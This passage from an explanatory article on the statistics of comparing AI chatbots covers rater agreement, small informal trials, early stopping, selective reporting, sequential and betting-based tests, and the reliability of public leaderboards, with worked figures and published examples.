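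A mixed model, which also gave 5, estimates an overall preference together with a personal lean for each rater and, if needed, an effect for each prompt. It can handle repeated raters and repeated prompts at once. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses one because each participant gave 16 ratings. No method can make up for having too few raters, though, because seven or ten people give only a rough idea of how much raters in general differ.

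### How often do raters agree?

Two people who compare the same chatbot answers often choose different winners. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three raters judged the same conversations, and any two of them picked the same winner 57.6% of the time on average. The seven story readers agreed on their overall preference in 51.9% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. The two researchers who judged personalized answers agreed more often, 69.6% of the time.

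Such percentages are better than they look, because two people can often disagree even when most people prefer the same answer. If 70% of people would prefer the first answer in a pair and 30% the second, two people chosen at random will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Measured agreement between raters can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two raters gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time. Agreement rises to 90.0% if it also includes cases where only one of them called a tie.

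People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. This was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Some changes may have been to "about the same", which counted as a different verdict. Two people with identical tastes would probably not agree much more often than this.

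Low agreement can also come from real differences in taste. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each pair of answers to open-ended tasks, such as writing a metaphor about time. Raters often split because both answers were good in different ways.

The paper on the story experiment argues that its readers differed in taste and weren't careless. It cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. This is weak evidence, because seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60, and on three or more pairs about 7% of the time. The reader who chose the reasoning model in 80% of pairs is better evidence. With the names hidden and the sides shuffled, someone clicking at random would almost never favor one kind of model that strongly.

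### What careless votes cost

If a share r of the votes is random, those votes split evenly between the two models on average. This multiplies the preference margin by (1 − r) and the number of votes needed by 1/(1 − r)². With r at 20%, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%, and the test needs 1.56 times as many votes, about 411 instead of 263.

| Share of random votes | A 60% win rate appears as | Votes needed for 90% power |
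|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 263 |
| 10% | 59% | 325 |
| 20% | 58% | 411 |
| 30% | 57% | 537 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,050 |

Adding random votes to a test lowers its power. A test with 400 careful votes and 100 random ones has about the same power as a test with 320 careful votes. It is therefore worth removing careless raters if a rule written in advance can identify them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. If all 151 had been random and stayed in the data, a test would have needed about 40% more votes to make up for them.

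Disagreement with other raters is a bad reason to remove someone. If 60% of tenants prefer A and 40% prefer B, the 40% may have read every email carefully, and dropping them would turn a modest preference into a unanimous one. Showing tenants the same pair again can help distinguish careful raters from careless ones, because tenants with an unusual but steady taste will mostly repeat their choices.

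## What can five or ten informal trials show?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models, ChatGPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the journalist Amanda Caswell gave both the same five prompts. The resulting article on the technology site Tom's Guide, *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts*, has "it wasn't even close" in its headline. According to *AI Face-Off*, the site's list of such comparisons, the test covered writing, reasoning, planning and decision-making, and one model won four of the five rounds. Caswell was the only judge and presumably knew which chatbot had written each answer.

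In five trials, two equally good chatbots would produce a 4–1 or 5–0 score more than a third of the time, so a 4–1 result isn't decisive. Five or ten prompts can reveal a particular mistake or a very large difference between two chatbots, but they can't establish a modest preference.

Many people choose a chatbot by running informal trials like this one on a few prompts, usually with the chatbots' names visible. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues call this "vibe-testing" in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026). They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical users, and 82% had done it. The researchers also used vibe-testing to choose the two AI models that helped them analyze their data.

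### Scores that chance alone can produce

Suppose a judge has no overall preference, so each decisive vote is like a fair coin toss. Five votes can come out in 32 equally likely ways. Two of these are sweeps, one for each model, so the p-value of a 5–0 score is 2/32, or 0.0625. That is above the usual limit of 0.05, and 5–0 is the most lopsided score possible, so a test with five prompts can never produce a significant result. Another ten of the 32 ways give a 4–1 score, so the chance of a score at least that lopsided is 12/32, or 37.5%.

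The same counting works for ten prompts, where there are 1,024 possible outcomes.

| Score | Chance of a score at least this lopsided between equal models | 95% confidence interval for the winner's true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 100% | 15–95% |
| 4–1 | 37.5% | 28–99.5% |
| 5–0 | 6.3% | 48–100% |
| 6–4 | 75% | 26–88% |
| 7–3 | 34% | 35–93% |
| 8–2 | 11% | 44–97% |
| 9–1 | 2.1% | 55–99.7% |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 69–100% |

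A model that wins 7 of 10 trials could have a true win rate as low as 35%, which would mean the judge clearly prefers the other model, or as high as 93%. The range of plausible win rates is even wider for Caswell's 4–1 result.

Six decisive votes are the fewest that can give a significant result, and only if all six go the same way (p = 0.03). Ties make significance harder to reach. If two of ten comparisons are ties, eight decisive votes remain, and even a 7–1 split is not significant (p = 0.07).

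When people run many small tests, at least one is also likely to produce a lopsided score. Tom's Guide lists at least four comparisons with five prompts each. A fifth, *I tested GPT-6.2 vs. Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 5 tasks* (Caswell, 2026), appeared two months after the ChatGPT-6 test and again used the phrase "it wasn't even close". If the two models in each of these five tests had been equally good, the chance of at least one score of 4–1 or 5–0 would have been about 90%.

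Judging which chatbot is better at each kind of task takes even more prompts. The day after the ChatGPT-6 test, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5?* recommended a chatbot for each of seven everyday tasks, and Caswell wrote that choosing "isn't as simple as picking a model". That may well be true, since one model can be better at planning and the other at writing. But with one prompt per task, every task has a winner unless the judge calls a tie, even if the models are equally good. With two prompts per task, equal models still produce a 2–0 score half the time.

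### How often the weaker model wins

Now suppose that one model is better and would win 60% of comparisons in the long run. The housing office's manager considered a preference of that size large enough to justify retraining the staff. In a five-prompt test, the weaker model still wins more comparisons 32% of the time. In a ten-prompt test, it does so 17% of the time and ties 20% of the time, so the better model fails to win 37% of these tests.

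| True win rate of the better model | It wins a five-prompt test | It wins a ten-prompt test | A ten-prompt test is a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 61% | 53% | 23% |
| 60% | 68% | 63% | 20% |
| 70% | 84% | 85% | 10% |
| 82% | 96% | 98% | 2% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

The ten-prompt test looks worse than the five-prompt test in the first two rows only because ten decisive votes can end in a draw, while five can't. If a coin toss settles draws, going from five prompts to ten raises the chance of identifying the better model only slightly, from 68% to 73% at a true win rate of 60%.

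### Why a significant result from ten votes must be an exaggeration

A test with ten decisive votes needs a score of 9–1 or 10–0 to be significant. If the true win rate is 60%, only about 5% of tests reach such a score, which is the test's power. In those tests, the winner gets at least 90% of the votes. That is at least 40 percentage points above an even split, while the true rate is 10 points above. Anyone who takes the significant result at face value will think the preference is at least four times as strong as it is.

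When the true win rate is 60%, ten votes can't give a result that is both accurate and significant, because the accurate score, 6–4, is far from significant. The problem shrinks as the number of votes grows.

| Decisive votes | Lowest win rate with a p-value below 0.05 | Power if the true win rate is 60% | Average win rate in significant results for the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 91% |
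| 20 | 75% | 13% | 78% |
| 50 | 66% | 24% | 69% |
| 100 | 61% | 46% | 64% |
| 263 | 56% | 90% | 61% |

With 100 votes, significant results still overstate the margin by about 40% on average. With 263, they are nearly accurate.

A significant result from a tiny test can also favor the wrong model. If the better model's true win rate is 60%, about one in 29 significant results from ten votes will favor the weaker model.

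### A 7–0 sweep with the names visible

Some informal trials pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Tom's Guide's *7-0 wipeout*, Claude 4.7 beat ChatGPT-5.5 on all seven prompts. A judge with no preference would pick the same chatbot on every prompt only about 1.6% of the time.

But the judge knew which model wrote each answer, and wrote of one wrong answer that ChatGPT "did exactly what I expected it to do". Suppose a judge gives one model 70% of votes even when the answers are equally good. That model would win all seven prompts about 8% of the time, roughly ten times as often as with an impartial judge. A small p-value rules out chance as the likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out favoritism.

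The score is also a poor measure of how much better the winner was. On a chemistry question in the same test, both chatbots reached the right conclusion, and Claude won because its explanation was "more academically sound". On a logic puzzle, ChatGPT gave solutions that broke the rules. Each result counted as one win, although many readers would care only about the second.

In a five-prompt trial, chance usually distorts the result more than seeing the chatbots' names does. The typical random error is about 22 percentage points, while labels in the Queneau and Wikipedia experiments shifted results by about 6 to 17 points compared with no labels. But those shifts are averages over many people, and a single judge devoted to one company may have a much stronger bias. Hiding the names takes almost no effort when there are only ten answers to shuffle.

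### How probable is it that the winner is better?

Someone choosing a chatbot usually wants to know the probability that the winner really is better, which a p-value doesn't measure. Bayesian statistics can calculate this probability, but only if the person first supplies a prior, which states how probable each true win rate seemed before the test.

A flat prior treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, a 5–0 sweep gives a probability of 63/64, or 98%, that the winner's true win rate is above 50%. This seems to support small trials strongly, and it is the best argument against dismissing a sweep because its p-value is 0.0625.

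The flat prior is a peculiar starting point, however, because it makes a model as likely to win more than 90% or less than 10% of comparisons as to win between 40% and 60%. Someone comparing two flagship models released in the same month would probably expect a closer contest. The prior Beta(20,20) represents that expectation as a bell-shaped curve centered on 50%, with about 95% of the probability between 35% and 65%.

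Updating such a prior means adding the winner's votes to the first number and the loser's to the second, so a 5–0 sweep turns Beta(20,20) into Beta(25,20). The probability that the winner is better is then only about 77%, and its estimated win rate is 25/45, or 56%. With the flat prior, Beta(1,1), the same sweep gives Beta(6,1) and an estimated win rate of 6/7, or 86%.

| Score | Probability that the winner is better, flat prior | The same, with Beta(20,20) |
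|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 89% | 67% |
| 5–0 | 98% | 77% |
| 7–3 | 89% | 72% |
| 10–0 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The prior matters this much because five votes contain little information. Beta(20,20) carries about as much weight as 40 earlier votes split evenly, so five new ones can't move it far. It takes four straight wins to make the winner at least 95% likely to be better under the flat prior, and twelve under Beta(20,20).

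Neither prior is right for every comparison. In half of Wilson Lee's Chatbot Arena pairs, the stronger model won at least 82% of decisive votes, and Beta(20,20) gives almost no probability to a win rate that high. For a new flagship against a small model from two years ago, the flat prior is probably more accurate. For ChatGPT-6 against Claude Opus 5.5, something like Beta(20,20) seems more reasonable, and a 4–1 score then gives the winner about a two-thirds chance of being better. This estimate applies only to one judge's taste on prompts like those five, and it assumes that the names didn't influence the judge.

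### Large differences and single failures

Small trials work well when the difference is large. For a pair like the median one in Lee's Arena data, five prompts are enough to pick the right winner 96% of the time. Someone who tries an old model and a current one on five emails will usually see which is better and doesn't need to collect 263 votes. But two equal models can also produce a 4–1 score, so the tester can't tell from the score alone whether one model is better.

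A single failure can also be informative, because it proves that the failure is possible. In the logic puzzle in *7-0 wipeout*, five people sit in a row, and the chatbot has to list every arrangement in which A is not at an end, B is exactly two seats from C, D is immediately to the left of E, and C is not next to A. ChatGPT listed two solutions, but there are none. D and E take two neighboring seats, and the other three include a pair exactly two seats apart only if D and E are at one end of the row. B and C then have to take that pair, which leaves A between them and next to C. Anyone can check this by hand, so the result doesn't depend on the judge's taste or on the chatbots' names being visible.

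One such answer shows that this model, with these settings, can invent a solution to an impossible puzzle. It doesn't show how often the model does this, or that Claude never does. One failure in five tries is compatible with any true failure rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

A few trials without an error show less than a single error does. If a chatbot gives five correct answers out of five, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%, and after ten out of ten it could be as high as 26% (both are upper limits at the 95% confidence level). If one draft invents a legal deadline, the housing office has good reason to have staff check every letter, but ten drafts without an invented deadline would not justify ending the checks.

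A few prompts can also be enough to measure how the answers differ, rather than which are better. Caswell's article has the subheading "One model kept digging while the other favored fast answers instead". Such a difference can be very consistent, and measuring it gives more information than voting on it. Suppose model A's answers to five prompts are longer than B's by 300, 350, 280, 410 and 360 words. The average difference is 340 words, with a 95% confidence interval of about 276 to 404, so A almost certainly writes longer answers to prompts of this kind. Votes on which answer is longer would record only that A's was longer each time, and five such votes would not be statistically significant. Finding out whether people prefer the longer answers still takes many votes.

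### Choosing for yourself and advising others

Like the translator, a person picking a chatbot for private use has to choose something, so even weak evidence helps. If one model would win 60% of comparisons by that person's own taste, choosing at random gives them the answer they prefer 50% of the time on average. Choosing the winner of a five-prompt trial raises this to about 54%, and knowing for certain which model is better for them would raise it to 60%. Five prompts provide a little over a third of the possible benefit, for perhaps half an hour's work. If the true win rate is 82%, they provide nearly all of the benefit. The person can also usually switch later.

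Another advantage of private trials is that the prompts come from the person's own work. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, the most common methods were trying tasks from one's own workflow and comparing answers side by side. The survey also found that 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

To see how much personal prompts can matter, the researchers had AI models rewrite standard coding problems for users with different levels of experience, then had AI judges pick the better answer from each user's point of view. When judges taking a beginner's view compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, one model's win rate was 9% on the original problems and 94% on the versions rewritten for beginners. It was 8% when the problems were reworded without the personal details, so rewording alone didn't cause the reversal. The judges were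 AI models imitating users, so this is weak evidence of how real beginners would vote. It does suggest that someone who wants a coding tutor should test chatbots on their own questions, even if a public ranking is based on far more votes.

A private trial reflects the tester's own work and tastes, which makes it a poor basis for public advice. People who read a headline such as "A beats B" may have different work and tastes, and they can't correct for the difference. They also can't tell whether the tester chose the prompts after seeing some answers, or stopped when one model was ahead. Five prompts can support a narrower claim, such as "I preferred A on four of my five prompts, and here they are."

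### When informal complaints revealed a real fault

Informal reports can correctly identify a problem before formal tests do. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the complaints first looked like normal variation, but three separate bugs had caused the problems. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of several models. The third, a fault in a compiler that translates program code for the chips, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

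The complaints alone couldn't have established any of this. Suppose the bug affected 16% of requests at random. Someone who sent five requests would have had a 42% chance of seeing no fault, so two careful, honest users could have reported opposite experiences.

People also make sincere complaints when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives a poor answer 10% of the time, and a million people each send it ten prompts. About 13,000 of them will get four or more poor answers by chance, and some will conclude that the model has become worse. People's standards can also rise, as Chen and colleagues found among Arena voters. A company that receives a few thousand complaints has to find out whether they were caused by a bug, chance or higher expectations.

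In this case the bugs also obscured one another. Anthropic explained that each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Its automated tests missed the problem too. Simon Willison's blog post about the bugs, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug lasted from August 5 to September 4, and detailed reports from users helped the company isolate the faults.

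Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled their subscriptions, that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three changes:

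- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The tool was supposed to discard its old reasoning once when the user returned, but it kept doing so at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
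- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

The users were right that something had become worse, but Anthropic had not replaced the models with weaker ones. All three changes were in the products built around the models, and programmers who used the models directly through the company's API were not affected. Comparing a few answers from March with a few from February could not have shown whether the models or the products had changed.

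Engineers had to run experiments to find the causes. Anthropic's own use of the tool and its automated tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Engineers took more than a week to track down the bug in idle sessions, which two unrelated changes had helped hide. To study the instruction about short answers, they removed lines from the tool's standing instructions and measured what changed. One test in a broader set showed a drop of 3%. If that means the success rate fell from, say, 70% to 67%, detecting the drop with 90% power would take about 5,000 tasks before the change and 5,000 different ones after it. No user could have measured that from a day's work, but users could supply specific examples for engineers to run again. Anthropic credits the people who sent or posted these examples with making it possible to find and fix the faults.

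## How do early stopping and selective reporting produce false winners?

A tester can make one of two equally good chatbots look better without changing any votes, by waiting to see some results before deciding when to stop, which answers to keep or which scores to publish. Unless stated otherwise, the two models in each example below are equally good, so each decisive vote is like a fair coin toss.

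### Stopping while one model is ahead

Suppose the translator plans to try up to ten prompts but, to save effort, will stop as soon as one chatbot leads by three. If the chatbots are equally good, the translator will still reach a convincing-looking score, such as 3–0 or 5–2, and name a winner 68% of the time. If the translator always ran all ten prompts, the final score would show a lead of three or more only 34% of the time.

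After the first prompt, one model leads by one. The leader has a 1/4 chance of winning both of the next two prompts, which ends the test. Otherwise, one of the models is again ahead by one, and the same odds apply to the following two prompts. After nine prompts, (3/4)⁴ or 32% of tests still have no winner, and the tenth prompt can't produce a lead of exactly three, so 68% of tests end with a winner.

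The rule also performs poorly when one model is better. If the better model's true win rate is 60%, the translator names a winner 73% of the time, and picks the weaker model in 23% of those cases.

Stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05 is safer than stopping at a lead of three, but repeated checking still raises the risk of a false winner well above 5%.

| Most votes the tester will collect | False winners if the tester checks once, at the end | False winners if the tester checks after every vote |
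|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 11% |
| 50 | 3% | 17% |
| 100 | 4% | 23% |

Each time the tester checks the votes, a lucky streak has another chance to pass the limit for declaring a winner, and the tester stops when one does. Without a maximum number of votes, a false winner is certain to appear eventually. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

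Checking for significance less often lowers the false positive rate, but not enough. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments that compare the average scores of two groups. Each experiment started with 10 people per group and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. Testing after every additional person in each group gave a false positive 22% of the time, and testing after every 20 gave one 13% of the time.

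### Giving one model another attempt

Many people press "regenerate" when a chatbot's answer disappoints them. If a tester does this only for model A and keeps the better of its two answers, A's win rate against an equally good model can rise from 50% to 67%, because each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best and two of them are A's. With three attempts, A has three of the four answers and wins 75% of the time. In general, the best of n answers beats a single answer from an equally good model n/(n + 1) of the time.

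These figures are upper limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the same limit for a model that writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The tester can reach it only by recognizing which of A's answers the raters will like best, and picking at random gives A no advantage.

A tester who regenerates A's answer only after A has lost gets the same result. A wins on half of the prompts at the first attempt. On the other half, B's answer has already beaten one from A, so it is probably a good one, and A's second attempt beats it only a third of the time. This raises A's win rate by about 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%.

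More prompts make this error worse, as with visible names. In a test with 100 prompts, a model that gets the best of two answers will have a significant win about 90% of the time. If the product writes several answers and selects one, the tester should test it that way. Otherwise, both models should get the same number of attempts, and the tester should use the same method to choose each model's answer.

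### One sweep among twenty testers

Selection can also happen when every single tester is careful. Suppose 20 people each compare the same two models on five prompts and follow the rules exactly. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of a 5–0 sweep for one model or the other, so the chance that at least one of the 20 sees a sweep is

1 − (15/16)²⁰ = 72%

Testers are also most likely to post a 5–0 sweep, since few people bother to announce a 3–2 score. If the models are equal, one tester picked in advance has a 6% chance of seeing a sweep, but the chance that at least one of 20 testers sees one is much higher. Readers who see only the posted sweep may wrongly apply the 6% figure to it. A company makes a similar selection when it privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

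If both models have equally enthusiastic users, readers should see about as many sweeps for A as for B, and will be less impressed by either. But if people post mainly in favor of one model, perhaps because it has just come out, readers will mostly see its sweeps. If the two models are equally good, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 20 testers sees that model win 5–0. If its rival has a true win rate of 60%, the chance is still 19%.

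The 20 testers could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand to combine their votes. If one tester then happened to pick the same chatbot every time, the win rate across all 100 votes would shift by only a few points.

### Choosing prompts and standards afterward

A journalist who tries ten prompts but has room for five will naturally want the five most interesting. If one model won all five of these, the article reports a sweep. In ten comparisons without ties, at least one model must win five or more, so the journalist can always choose five prompts that show a sweep. If each model is equally likely to win each comparison, the journalist has a 62% chance of being able to show a sweep for a particular model chosen in advance.

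Dropping prompts has a similar effect. Suppose a tester who likes A runs ten prompts and then removes two that A lost, because one was a trick question and the other was "not what people use chatbots for". Both objections may be reasonable, but the tester didn't look for similar faults in the prompts that A won. A's chance of finishing ahead rises from 38% to 62%, and B's falls from 38% to 17%. In a test with 100 prompts, removing ten of A's losses raises its chance of a significant win from under 2% to 18%.

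Some prompts should be excluded, for example when a server error cuts an answer short. Someone who doesn't know which answer won should decide which ones. Simmons and colleagues also ask researchers who exclude data to report the result with those data included, so readers can see whether the exclusions decided the outcome.

The standard for a good answer can also change from prompt to prompt. A judge may choose A's answer on one prompt because it is more accurate, and on the next because it is friendlier, even though B's is more accurate. Suppose each model is more accurate on half the prompts and friendlier on half, and the two qualities are unrelated. A judge who always applies the standard that favors A will give it 75% of the votes. Choosing the standard only once, for the whole test, can still favor one model. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, researchers who could choose between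 two related measures and their average got a false positive 9.5% of the time. When they had four such choices, including when to stop collecting data, the rate was 61%.

### Why honest testers get false winners

Simmons and colleagues stress that these choices are "not the by-product of malicious intent". Researchers want to find something and often can't tell which choice is right, so they can sincerely conclude that the one that gave a clear result is best.

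To show how far this can go, the three researchers ran a real experiment and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. They compared the students' birth dates with those of students who had heard another song (p = 0.04). Every statement in the report was true, but it left out that the team had analyzed the data after roughly every ten participants, that a third group had heard a different song, and that the students had answered many other questions. It mentioned that the analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, but not that the p-value was 0.33 without this adjustment.

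Stopping early can feel responsible. Ramdas and colleagues quote Dana Carney, who led a well-known study of "power posing" and later disavowed its conclusion. Her team checked the results after each small batch of people, and she recalled that at the time "it seemed like saving money". In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

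Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when someone analyzes the data only once, if different data would have led to a different analysis. Suppose the housing office collects 200 votes, 50 on each of four kinds of email, and A leads by only 104 to 96. A manager notices that A won 33 of the 50 votes on repair requests (p = 0.03). This makes sense because A gives clearer instructions, so the office reports that A is better for repairs.

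Although the manager calculated only one p-value and didn't search for a good one, the office would have reported the result for rent arrears instead if B had won there, and would have found an equally sensible reason. If the models are equally good, at least one of the four kinds of email will still show a significant winner about one time in eight. The p-value of 0.03 is too small because it doesn't account for the other three reports the office might have written.

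Honest researchers can make this kind of error too, and their honesty can make it harder to notice. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, a blog post about a discredited food researcher, Gelman (2018) worries that scientists who know they aren't cheating will assume their research is fine.

### A fixed number of trials and a full report

The simplest remedy is to write down the number of votes first, collect exactly that many and report every result. Simmons and colleagues say the choice of stopping rule is secondary. It could be "100 votes" or "as many votes as we can collect by Friday". Both work because the way people vote can't influence when the test ends.

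The same plan should also state which prompts to use, how many answers each model may write, what question the raters will answer, and what would justify an exclusion. Researchers who want others to be able to check the plan preregister it by depositing a dated copy in a public registry before collecting data. For an informal trial, a message to a colleague is enough, such as "I'll get one answer from each model to ten emails from last week, pick the one I'd rather send each time, and tell you the score whatever it is."

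Even with a plan, the office can report an unexpected result, such as A doing well on repair requests, provided it says that it noticed this after seeing the votes. It should then test the idea on new repair requests, with the number of votes set in advance. Reusing the original 50 votes would count any chance advantage A had in them twice.

Preregistration doesn't prevent people from leaving whole tests unpublished, and Simmons and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own rules. If 20 people each write a perfect plan and only the one who gets a sweep publishes, the published report will contain no fault. Readers can discover the other 19 tests only if the testers registered them or promised to publish the results.

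### Wald's sequential test

A fixed number of trials can be wasteful. During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and recording which did better each time. The standard method required a fixed number of firings, such as 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see after a few hundred that one design was clearly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, of a government statistics group, couldn't solve the problem and took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

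Wald (1945) published a solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. For chatbots, the tester picks two possible values for A's true win rate, such as 50% and 60%, and starts a score at 1. A vote for A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely if the rate is 60% as if it is 50%, so the tester multiplies the score by 1.2. A vote for B is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely, so the tester multiplies the score by 0.8.

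The test ends when the score reaches an upper or a lower limit. To keep false claims for A to about 5% and missed 60% preferences to about 10%, the limits are

upper limit = (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18

lower limit = 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105

The tester concludes that raters prefer A if the likelihood ratio reaches 18, or that A doesn't have a 60% win rate if the ratio falls to 0.105. The test takes about 120 votes on average if the true win rate is 60% and about 100 if it is 50%. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 210. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average at either win rate.

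The saving is an average, so an unlucky test can run longer than 210 votes. The tester also has to choose both limits beforehand and follow them. If the money runs out at a score of 6, before the test reaches either limit, the test has no verdict.

### A bet that allows looking at any time

A newer family of tests lets people stop collecting votes at any time, for any reason. Ramdas and colleagues explain these tests as bets. The tester imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and, before each vote, bets 20% of their current money on model A at even odds. A win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2, and a win for B multiplies it by 0.8. The tester waits until the money reaches 20 units before claiming that raters prefer A.

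The multipliers are the same as in Wald's test, but there is no lower limit and no obligation to continue. These are some of the possible results:

| Votes for A and B | Gambler's money |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2.5 |
| 17–0 | 22 |
| 60–40 | 7.5 |
| 61–39 | 11 |
| 90–60 | 20.5 |

If the models are equally good, the bet is fair, because the gambler is equally likely to end a round with 1.2 or 0.8 times the money, which average to 1. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average for a gambler who can't go into debt.

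Suppose 1,000 testers each compare two equal models in this way, starting with 1,000 units of money in total. Each tester may stop at any time, and those who reach 20 units stop there. On average, the testers will together have at most 1,000 units at the end. Everyone who makes a false claim holds at least 20 of those units, so on average at most 50 testers, or 5%, can make one. The general version of this result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

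If A's true win rate is 60%, the money tends to grow by about 2% per vote and reaches 20 after roughly 150 votes on average. Half of such tests finish within about 120 votes, but one in ten needs more than 300. A test that allows early looks at the results needs stronger evidence to declare a winner. A score of 61–39 is significant in a test planned for exactly 100 votes, but it leaves the gambler with only 11, short of the 20 required.

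This bet can show only that raters prefer A. To test for a preference in either direction, the tester gives half a unit to a gambler who bets on A and half to one who bets on B, and claims a winner when their combined money reaches 20. The risk of a false claim stays at 5%, but detecting a 60% win rate now takes roughly 190 votes on average. Running two full one-unit bets and claiming a winner when either reaches 20 could double the risk.

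The size of the stake also matters. A 20% stake is ideal when A's true win rate is 60%, but if the win rate is below about 55%, the gambler tends to lose money even though A is better. Khosravi and Huo (2026) solve this in *Rank Confidence Sequences* by dividing the money among five gamblers, whose stakes range from 3% to 50%. The 5% limit still holds because an average of fair bets is also fair.

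### Sequential tests for comparing AI models

Several research groups applied these ideas to AI models in 2026. Khosravi and Huo simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods made at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, while their own method did so in 1.6%. When they checked only once, at a planned time, the ordinary methods erred in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the extra errors. Their method is for models that answer the same graded questions and doesn't cover pairwise votes.

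*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* presents a method that updates the evidence as people's votes arrive and uses a kind of tournament to direct new comparisons to the models that are hardest to separate. Comparing more models requires stronger evidence, because every pair is another chance for a false claim. According to Khosravi and Huo, the method divides the permitted 5% among all claims of the form "this model is better than that one". Six models allow 30 such claims, so a gambler would have to reach 600 instead of 20. With the 20% stake, that takes about 320 votes for a pair with a 60% win rate.

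An office that doesn't need to check the results after every vote can schedule its checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method from medical trials that applies the same stricter limit at each planned check. With five evenly spaced checks, the p-value has to be below about 0.016 instead of 0.05. To detect a 60% win rate with 90% power, the housing office would have to plan for about 320 decisive votes instead of 263. On average it would need only about 180, because most tests would end early.

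A tester can also stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, whoever is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this kind of rule when the goal is to measure performance rather than prove a difference. Zhou, Ye and colleagues warn in *CELEUS* that ordinary intervals may contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level when testers keep updating them to decide when to stop. This risk is probably small for win rates, because the interval's width depends mostly on the number of votes. A 5-point margin of error takes about 385 votes at a 50% win rate and about 325 at 70%.

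Close contests still take many votes under all of these methods. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes in a survey of ways to shorten tests that nearly equal models may need almost the whole test anyway. At a true win rate of 52%, even a gambler who knows the ideal stake, 4% of current money, needs about 3,700 votes on average to reach 20 times the starting amount. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* used a test that allows constant checking to compare neighboring models on a leaderboard, and five of the nine pairs remained unresolved.

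The betting test also protects only against checking the results during the test and choosing when to stop. It assumes that if the models are equally good, the next vote is equally likely to go either way. Regenerated answers, visible names and dropped prompts all break that assumption. Suppose the models are equally good, but A secretly generates two answers to each prompt and only the better one is shown. If A then wins 67% of the votes, the gambler who bets on A will reach 20 after about 65 votes.

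## How reliable are public leaderboards built on millions of votes?

By November 22, 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes. Arena (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A seven-point lead means voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's about 51% of the time.

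Millions of votes can reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but they often can't determine the order of models with similar scores. They also don't correct for who votes or for which versions of a model a company chooses to enter.

### From votes to scores

Arena hides the models' names until after each vote, and Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to find and discard conversations that mentioned a model or its maker.

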